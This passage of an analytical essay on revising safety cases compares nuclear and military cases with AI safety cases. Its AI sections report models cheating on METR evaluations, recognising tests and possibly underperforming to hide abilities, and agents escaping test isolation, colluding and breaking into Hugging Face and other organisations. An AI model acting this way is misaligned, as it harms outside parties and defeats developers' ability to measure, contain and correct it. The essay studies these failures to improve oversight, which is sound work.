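Reactor 4 kept running until its planned inspection in October 2018. The result, 319 cracked bricks at 99.9 per cent confidence, was within the allowance of 350. In the months before that, nobody had confirmed by inspection that the number was within the allowance, so the decision to keep the reactor running had depended on a forecast.

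ONR's inspectors attended the inspection of Reactor 3, so EDF could not withhold an unwelcome result from the regulator. EDF had also set the threshold for a new safety case before anyone knew the count. The reactor was already shut, and EDF had to justify restarting it. TEPCO's managers, by contrast, would have had to stop or modify a working plant because of an estimate that the regulator had not seen.

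The evidence was also clearer at Hunterston, where inspectors could count cracks, whereas TEPCO had a disputed calculation and Boeing had one slow response in a simulator. Hindsight probably makes the warnings at Fukushima and Boeing look more decisive than they did at the time. Companies presumably also receive many alarming results that later prove wrong, and few of those become well known. No severe earthquake has tested EDF's conclusion about Hunterston.

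The United States grounded the 737 MAX 135 days after the first crash, and that delay is harder to excuse by saying the danger was clear only in hindsight. By November 2018 Boeing and the FAA knew that a crew had failed to respond as the safety assessment assumed. Yet the interim measure was an instruction to pilots, which still relied on crews responding promptly and correctly to the same fault.

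## How should a revised safety case be judged?

At Hunterston B, EDF raised the number of cracked bricks it considered tolerable from 700 to 1,900 and kept its conclusion that the reactors were safe to run. The operators at Yucca Mountain, Forsmark and Drigg also kept their conclusions when inputs changed or critics disputed them. A conclusion may survive every revision because it is robust, or because the operator would have reached it whatever the evidence showed.

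Suppose a regulator is 90 per cent sure that a system is safe before reading its safety case, and that operators of safe systems conclude "safe" 99 per cent of the time. If operators of unsafe systems reach the same conclusion only 10 per cent of the time, a safety case that concludes "safe" should raise the regulator's confidence to about 99 per cent. If they reach it 90 per cent of the time, the safety case is very weak evidence, and confidence should rise only to about 91 per cent.

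### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks many real safety cases are of the second kind. In her slides *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that people can always find an argument that a system is safe, even when it is dangerous. She studied the subject after advising the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. She argued against the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

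Leveson's main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret other evidence to fit it. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that it is. In a 2014 summary on a mailing list for safety engineers, she adds that reviewers have the same bias and that no regulator can be expert in every kind of argument an operator might use. Limited staffing makes this worse. She reports that about 100 Norwegian officials oversaw 105 offshore installations, while about 60 American inspectors covered 3,500.

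Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation, in which the rules specify the analysis or design features a system needs. Leveson argues that a required process avoids the bias because the operator does not choose what to show the regulator.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturers had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before, after four years of work. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He said the people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

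Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, described the failings in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case, and few there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or poorly controlled. He called military safety cases of the period self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people who wrote them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe.

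Haddon-Cave also recommended a list of traps to avoid in safety cases, written by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic safety case", which Kelly sums up as "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". This describes a bad revision well, but a good revision can also begin by admitting that something doesn't work as intended.

Leveson's slides say the Nimrod investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. This goes further than Haddon-Cave, who listed the outsourced safety case as one of seven factors, alongside poor design, decades of tolerated fuel leaks, and budget cuts. He called safety cases "invaluable" if properly used, and wanted the military to keep them in a shorter form, write them in-house with help from air and ground crews, and rename them "risk cases". The new name did not catch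 on, but the British military's current manual, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls he and Kelly described. ONR also lists them in an appendix to its guidance for nuclear inspectors.

### What practitioners reply

Peter Wilkinson helped develop Britain's offshore safety case rules after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says it is why British and Australian regulators put so much weight on challenging what operators submit. He thinks Leveson relied too heavily on Nimrod, a seriously flawed safety case. He also objects that she gave no source for her claim that offshore drilling and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates.

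Wilkinson's answer to the bias works only where the regulator has enough skilled staff, and Leveson doubts the United States could provide them. His evidence that safety cases help is also limited. He cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But the review covered perceived benefits, and a company can feel better informed without having fewer accidents.

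Other engineers doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked on the mailing list why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer from it too. A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen no systematic bias among assessors of safety cases, and knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems. These are personal impressions, and biased assessors might not notice their own bias.

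Prescriptive regulation later failed in a similar way with the 737 MAX. Boeing's assumption about pilots was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Following a set process stops an operator from omitting a required analysis, but it does not correct a mistaken assumption in the rules. It also did not ensure that the FAA heard about the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond.

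Several researchers who favour safety cases accept the criticism about bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it credible, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how closely Leveson's list of problems matches Haddon-Cave's. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether better practice can control the bias.

### Five tests of a revision

Outsiders can often find out what an operator had committed to before the bad news came and where its later arguments came from, even though nobody can inspect its motives. The five questions below rely on this evidence.

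*Was the new value inside the range stated beforehand?* If so, the operator had already allowed for it and the conclusion needs no new argument. If not, the operator knew less than it thought, and its other ranges deserve more doubt too, particularly if the same people chose them in the same way. An operator could pass this test by stating a very wide range, so it should also have published the result at the unfavourable end of that range.

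*Did the operator write down in advance what would make it withdraw the claim?* An operator that chooses a threshold after seeing the measurement is in effect choosing whether to keep the system running, whereas beforehand it doesn't know which threshold will be convenient. A condition that only starts a study is much weaker than one that stops operation, because the operator can keep running the system during the study, as TEPCO did at Fukushima.

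*Is there independent evidence for the changes that offset the bad news?* If ten inputs multiply through to a dose and an operator lowers each by 20 per cent, the dose falls about ninefold, even though each change may be honest. Most cautious calculations are more pessimistic than necessary in places, and a team whose safety case is in trouble will look for those places. The evidence is more convincing if it predates the problem or was collected for another purpose. It also helps if the same search produced corrections that made the result worse.

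*Did the operator report the remaining margin?* An operator whose margin falls from 10 to 4 and then to 1.5 can say each time that the system meets the limit. Readers who see the margins will know that after one more revision of the same size, it would not. If the limit or the measure of safety changes, the operator should calculate the result under both the old and the new version at least once.

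*Did someone without a stake check the revision?* If reviewers tend to share the author's bias, as Leveson argues, they need access to the model and should be explicitly asked to find out how the claim could be false, not just whether they agree with it. Reviewers who helped choose the method are also less independent than they appear.

| Test | Yucca Mountain: water, 1995–2008 | Sweden: copper corrosion | Drigg: start of erosion, 2011–2026 | Hunterston B: cracked bricks, 2018–2021 |
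|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value in stated range | No: 7.7 mm a year, against at most 2 | No new value established | Later than the 2011 range, but within the variants tested | No: 505, against 350 allowed, though 700 analysed |
| Withdrawal condition set in advance | None known | None known; SSM can refuse later stages | Deadline for a new safety case; no critical date known | Yes, for restart: more than 13 new cracks |
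| Independent evidence for offsetting changes | Partial: field tests of seepage, but no long record of corrosion | Not needed for the 1 mm bound; SSM did not endorse the doses if all canisters fail | Date moved favourably; lower gas risk depends on the cap | Partial: full-size channel tests, but disputable changes to the earthquake model |
| Remaining margin reported | Yes, but the measure of safety had changed | Yes: risk about a tenth of the limit | Yes: none left for beach walkers | Yes: about twice the forecast number |
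| Disinterested check | Review Board and regulator's staff; hearing unfinished | SSM, a court and outside specialists | 2011 case reviewed; 2026 review pending | ONR and independent statisticians |

The table shows where the revisions were weakest, but it cannot validate the tests, because the same cases helped to suggest them. Yucca Mountain does worst, mainly because the department changed the water estimate, the design, the models and the measure of safety within a few years. Those changes make the result hard to trust, but they do not show that the repository would exceed the dose limits. The doses calculated in 2008 were no more than one-fiftieth of the limits.

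SKB's bound does well on the third test because the company started from its critics' hydrogen measurements and needed no favourable change elsewhere in the safety case. The bound still depends on the disputed conversion of those measurements into a corrosion rate.

Only Hunterston had a known numerical trigger, and it governed the restart, not permanent closure. The other cases could have had one. SKB, for example, could say in advance how much corrosion would have to increase from one retrieved test package to the next to show that trapped air was not the cause.

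### Preparing a safety case for revision

In a long safety case, engineers can easily lose track of which claims depend on a given number. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe how to find those claims when new evidence, new regulations or a design change challenges the argument. Their method uses a Goal Structuring Notation diagram, which links each claim to the narrower claims and evidence beneath it. Engineers mark the challenged item and follow the links upwards to every claim that may no longer hold. They have to record these claims before proposing a repair, which gives modest protection against apologetic safety cases.

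At Yucca Mountain, such a diagram would have linked the early limit of 0.5 millimetres a year to the theory that water stays in the rock matrix. Once there was evidence of flow through fractures, the diagram would have shown that the limit was no longer supported. However, a diagram contains only the links people thought to draw. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort.

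Tracing shows which claims a change might affect but not whether the change is large enough to matter. *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat) and *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases* (Jaradat and Bate) address this with sensitivity analysis. The later method starts from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident, with a probability for each failure. If the total probability of an accident is below the permitted level, engineers can calculate how far each failure's probability could rise before the safety claim fails. They record in a "safety contract" what has to stay true and what to recheck if it does not. *Contracts-Based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat) extends the method by comparing the recorded thresholds with operating data.

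Separate limits on each input can miss a combined effect, just as screening small changes can. If a claim has a margin of a factor of two and the result is proportional to the product of two inputs, each input could rise by half, well within its own limit, but together they would raise the result by a factor of 2.25 and break the claim.

Defeaters can express doubts that no existing parameter captures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. The critics' hydrogen measurements were a rebutting defeater for SKB's claim that copper hardly reacts with pure water. The possibility that the hydrogen came from the steel chamber undercut those measurements. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks authors to search for defeaters, record them, and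 build a "countercase" for the opposite conclusion. A dated record makes it harder to claim later that nobody had thought of a problem. But authors may list only doubts they can answer, so critics need a way to add their own.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli) proposes keeping the argument up to date throughout a system's life, with an example from aviation. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view, in which engineers establish enough confidence at the design stage to approve a system. On that view, if they have to change the argument after operation begins, it was invalid from the start. This standard discourages people from admitting that they have learned something.

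Engineers can check a safety case against operating data by using safety performance indicators, which are part of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold attached to a claim, and crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim may be false. However, if engineers frequently update the failure rate and move the threshold to match, the safety case can stay current while the system gets worse. The old threshold should stay in force until someone has justified a new one.

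### From an alarm to a withdrawn claim

A hypothetical fuel depot has 40 tanks, and its operator claims that each will overflow no more than once in 10,000 years. Filling goes wrong about once every five years at each tank, staff miss the high-level alarm 1 time in 20, and the automatic shut-off valve fails 1 time in 200. If these failures are independent, each tank overflows once in 5 × 20 × 200 = 20,000 years. That leaves a margin of a factor of two, so the valves' failure rate can double to 1 in 100 before the claim fails.

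Staff test every valve once a month. In 480 tests a year they should see two or three failures. The operator decides in advance that five failures in a year, which would put the measured rate above 1 in 100, will start a review. If the review has not shown within 30 days that the claim still holds, the claim lapses and the depot stops filling the tanks. Valves exactly as reliable as assumed would still trigger a review about one year in ten. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but would miss more valves that had deteriorated.

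One year, the valves fail nine tests, or about 1 in 53. If the valves were as reliable as the operator assumed, this many failures would occur less than once in 1,000 years. At the new failure rate, a tank overflows about once in 5,300 years. Engineers find that the overflow claim relies on the valve tests, and so does a second claim, that the valves can isolate a leaking pipe. They then record a defeater: the residue that jammed the valves may also jam the gauges that set off the alarm. If the alarm always failed along with the valve, a tank would overflow about once in 270 years.

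A manager points out that staff have become more careful, and suggests that filling now goes wrong only once in ten years. This change alone would bring the calculated figure to about once in 10,700 years, which is just good enough. But the manager has no filling records to support the new estimate, and it would not remove the doubt about the gauges. After 30 days the operator withdraws both claims and stops filling the tanks. It can make new claims once it has replaced the valves and tested the gauges separately.

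### Do these methods work?

There is little evidence that any of these methods prevents accidents. According to the literature review *Safety Case Maintenance*, companies still update safety cases by hand, which is expensive and prone to error, and the proposed methods tend to flag more of the argument than a change affects. That is safer than missing an affected part, but engineers who check many false warnings may start to ignore them.

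Most of the support for these methods comes from demonstrations. Jaradat and Bate applied their technique to an aircraft wheel-braking system. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which looks for indicators for robots that work beside people, says practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce. Demonstrations show that engineers can carry out a method, but not that it helps them catch errors they would otherwise have missed. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that practitioners have used defeaters on real systems, but use alone does not show that defeaters reduce bias.

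Hunterston is more encouraging, because a threshold chosen in advance required EDF to produce a new safety case before restarting a reactor. But it is only one example, from an industry with a strong regulator, and nobody knows what EDF and ONR would have done without the threshold.

Leveson and Wilkinson agree that few rigorous studies have examined safety cases in general. Major accidents are rare, and countries and industries differ in too many other ways for simple comparisons. In his reply to Leveson on the mailing list, Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, suggested studying smaller questions first, such as whether an explicit argument helps reviewers find weaknesses and whether reviewers miss more weaknesses when told that a system is probably safe. Researchers could plant errors in a safety case, give it to two groups of reviewers, and tell only one group that the system had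 run for 30 years without an accident. Rae also suggested that people on opposite sides of such disputes design the experiments together, so that neither side could easily dismiss the result.

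## Which uncertain quantities do AI safety cases rest on, and how far have they moved?

The numbers behind a safety argument for advanced AI can change within weeks, while those behind a nuclear waste repository usually take years. This is partly because the AI measurements are new and partly because developers keep building more capable models.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe three ways to argue that such a system is safe enough:

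- An inability argument claims that the system could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried.
- A safeguards argument accepts that it might be able to, and claims that measures around it, such as monitoring or restricted access, would prevent the harm.
- A trustworthiness argument claims that the system would not use its dangerous abilities to cause harm.

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to suit the systems then in use, and the other two types of argument to become necessary as systems grew more dangerous. They took the term "inability argument" from Clymer and colleagues, who had set out a similar classification earlier that year.

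Each argument depends on a different measurement, and each measurement counts as evidence of safety only under certain conditions.

| Argument | Main measured quantity | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Performance on difficult or dangerous tasks, compared with a threshold | The tests bring out the system's full ability |
| Safeguards | Share of harmful attempts that the safeguards stop | Real attempts are no harder to stop than the testers' attempts |
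| Trustworthiness | Rate of misbehaviour in tests | The system behaves the same way outside tests |

Buhl and colleagues also sketch a sample safety case whose goal is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million a year. Nobody can measure such a small probability directly, so the sample case relies on capability limits chosen by experts. It allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the system, as well as for some further training. Once improvements exceed these allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case.

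### How to measure a time horizon

Many inability arguments could use the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The figure describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

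METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026 but an 80 per cent horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. If the same curve held for much longer tasks, the model would complete a 160-hour task about 18 per cent of the time. A 12-hour horizon is therefore weak support for a claim that a model cannot do 160-hour tasks.

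In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made its curves too shallow. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent time horizons by up to 20 per cent, and estimates the size of several other uncertainties.

| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fitting mistake, now corrected | Up to 20% lower |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
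| Errors in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |

When METR replaced Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's record. The fitted curve dropped more steeply after the change, so it crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks also reduced the horizon, to about 7 hours.

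Most of these adjustments make models look less capable, which helps a developer argue inability. The March 2026 correction therefore differs from the higher water estimate at Yucca Mountain, which weakened the operator's argument. But the data for long tasks are thin. METR (2026) says it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and had estimated the rest.

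### Three values for one model

A decision about scoring can matter far more than any of these corrections. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR (2026) gives three estimates of its 50 per cent horizon:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours
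- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considers none of these values robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to measure honest work. Counting it this way is less cautious in an inability argument, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly, and because the ability to exploit flaws is part of the danger for some kinds of harm. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids scoring them as either failures or successes, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

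METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Relying on this evidence is reasonable, but it means the conclusion depends less on METR's own measurement than a reader might assume.

### When would an inability claim expire?

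Suppose a developer claims that none of its models can carry out some dangerous project, and agrees to withdraw the claim once its best model reaches a 50 per cent horizon of 160 hours, about four weeks of full-time human work. Suppose also that the horizon of its best model doubles every 122 days, or roughly four months. If the horizon is now *h* hours, the claim lasts for

122 × log₂(160/*h*) days

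The table applies this to the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column uses the ends of METR's intervals.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | Claim lasts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 466 days | 244 to 610 days |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 143 days | Already failed to 442 days |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Already failed | No interval given |

The claim would expire in early October 2027 under the first estimate and in mid-November 2026 under the second, counting from 26 June 2026, the date of METR's post. Under the third estimate, the developer should not have made the claim at all.

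With the lowest horizon, the threshold is about 14 times the measured value, similar to the smallest margin SKB calculated for Forsmark. The Swedish margin shrinks only if an input turns out to be wrong, while the AI margin disappears in about 15 months even if every measurement was right, because the developer keeps releasing better models.

Because growth is exponential, an error in the starting horizon shifts the date by the same number of days however far off the date is. A 20 per cent cut, the largest in METR's correction, delays it by about 39 days, and an error of a factor of two moves it by 122 days. The time until the date is proportional to the doubling time. If the doubling time halved to 61 days, the 466 days would shrink to 233 and the 143 days to 72.

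Extrapolating the trend is also risky. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how difficult they are for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models passed through this easier range quickly, a trend that includes it may be too steep for longer tasks, and the claim could hold for longer than the formula predicts.

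The writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks, which are messier than METR's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. If the relevant horizon were a tenth of METR's, the claim in the example would last about 405 days longer.

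Whether a developer could use that argument depends on the harm. Naam's evidence is about research work inside companies. Breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, so it may resemble METR's tasks more closely.

The task suite METR used also could not have shown when a model passed the 160-hour threshold. It contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with it. The developer would therefore have had to withdraw the claim on the basis of a forecast.

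METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve at tasks that a computer can check but did worse at those needing judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed evaluations, and METR staff found none of them useful. The longer tasks should make an expiry condition easier to enforce, although a single time horizon then has to summarise abilities that are diverging.

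With an expiry condition, readers at least know when to stop relying on a claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that findings from outside audits of AI companies lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. It warns that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

### Cyber capability can rise suddenly

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unaided. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and later revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend too. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and about 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A developer who had used the first estimate to schedule its next review would have scheduled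 it too late.

The Institute's latest result looked more like a sudden jump than a smooth trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports on the Institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, which has fairly strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

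An inability claim based on this network would have been correct for GPT-5.6 Sol and wrong for its successors. Testers could not have predicted the jump from the success rate alone, because it stayed at zero until then, much as a corroding container releases nothing until its wall fails. They could anticipate such a jump only if they also recorded how far each failed attempt got, or used networks of intermediate difficulty.

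The Institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right condition for an inability argument, but the result does not measure the risk from the version customers use. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could avoid detection by a capable security team. Even so, a developer could hardly argue from this test that such models lack the ability to attack a company. The developer would have to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

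### How fast is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic set a threshold for the use of AI in its own research, which is reached when AI speeds up the work enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company plans to make its models harder to steal and monitor its AI development more thoroughly by the time it reaches this threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to examine the claim.

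Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test results gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

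Anthropic had earlier published lower estimates, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It put the figure at 1.5 or more in the document published with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A safety claim that relies only on released models can therefore already be out of date when the developer publishes it.

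Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part due to AI. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If the total speed-up is 1.9, AI contributes about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. On this simple division, AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is below the threshold, while the total is almost at it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

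The data cannot settle the question because the interval extends well to either side of 2. METR also acknowledges that its index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal polls, up to 12 times for their own work, but METR treated these as very weak evidence.

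Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. These are serious limits, but METR was able to publish its main conclusions, which were less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own statement in August. Anthropic's influence is therefore less likely to have shaped them.

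### What if a model recognises the test?

Trustworthiness arguments depend on how a model behaves when testers watch it. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 300 test situations that would let it. If the tests are independent and representative, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in less than about 1 per cent of such situations, because the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

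But if the model recognises 270 of the situations as tests and behaves well in those for that reason, only the other 30 provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. If it recognises all 300, the results support no bound. Adding more tests of the same kind would not help much. The tests that matter most may also be the easiest to recognise, since a convincing opportunity to cause a disaster is hard to stage.

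A model that can tell when it is being tested can also undermine inability arguments. It could deliberately do badly on tests of a dangerous ability, and its developer would then underestimate what it can do.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often the model recognised tests. The correction in the example requires that rate. A rate based only on cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test would probably be a lower limit, because a model may notice a test without writing that down.

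METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, since this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse tendencies too. It warned that if evaluators observe much less misbehaviour in later models, those models may have become more trustworthy or may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which has happened, and that ordinary testing before release cannot provide that access.

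Some developers summarise this evidence in words. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September. It was right to publish the increase, but readers cannot tell from the two ratings whether the estimated risk rose by half or tenfold, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would consider it unacceptable.

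### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of about 1,200 AI agents, which are models that act through software tools with little human direction. The test's safety depended on isolating the agents, which were not supposed to affect outside systems or work with one another.

Both assumptions were wrong. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that they accessed its production database. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that agents from its own test were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

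METR also investigated, and reported in August that the agents had communicated on a large scale and that about 700 had joined the attack. If each agent had independently had a 1 per cent chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. A safety calculation that scaled up from the behaviour of single agents would have left out the main danger, because it had no input for agents influencing each other. EDF's crack forecasts for Hunterston had a similar gap.

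Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. According to its post of 31 August, it stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI strengthened its controls and, in early August, paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet them. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI was right to treat the failure as more than a fault in one test, because training and internal use also relied on keeping agents within set limits.

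The revised assumption soon failed again. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run. The company then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models when they could operate software tools. Press accounts differ on the cause of the pause, which the Associated Press linked to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

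OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. That condition leaves the judgement to OpenAI, whereas EDF's restart threshold at Hunterston was a number fixed before the inspection.

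## Which arguments could carry over to advanced AI?

An AI developer could easily copy Hunterston's restart threshold, because it only has to write down a number before running a test. Other arguments from the nuclear cases are harder to borrow because they concerned rock, copper and graphite, which change slowly, obey well-known physical laws and behave the same whether or not they are being tested. With AI, a more capable model may arrive within weeks, no known laws limit what a model can do, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

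### Margin

SKB could state that the Swedish limit was at least 14 times the calculated dose because both figures have the same unit. Most capability thresholds for AI are descriptions, so a developer can't express a model's distance from them as a ratio. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for cyber attacks if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

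OpenAI builds its margin into the decision rule instead. It treats the result of a one-off capability test as a lower bound, since better prompting or software may bring out more ability. It has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it then extended its strictest monitoring rules to all use of Astra with software tools.

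This works like a conservative value in a dose calculation, but readers cannot tell how much of the margin remains. A developer could show them by stating the margin as time. If it expects its models to cross a threshold in nine months and needs three months to prepare safeguards, its margin is six months.

### Bounding arguments

The most reliable bounds in waste disposal come from conservation of matter. No more water can enter a hill than falls on it or flows into it. The oxygen trapped around a Swedish canister can corrode only about 25 micrometres of its copper if the corrosion is even, however fast the reaction runs. There is no comparable bound on a neural network's abilities. Developers know how much computation they used to train a model, but they keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

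Developers can try to limit what the model can reach. An agent that controls an account with £1,000 and no credit should be unable to spend £2,000, however capable it is, but only if it cannot break into the bank's software or persuade someone to lend it money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got past a limit of this kind.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI says it now cuts whole computing clusters off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. These attempts are a sensible test, but they show only that present models failed to find a way out. Physical disconnection would be a better bound than a software barrier, because a more capable model might find a flaw in the software that present models missed. Either bound is less useful after release,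 when customers want the model to reach their files and the internet.

### Independent barriers

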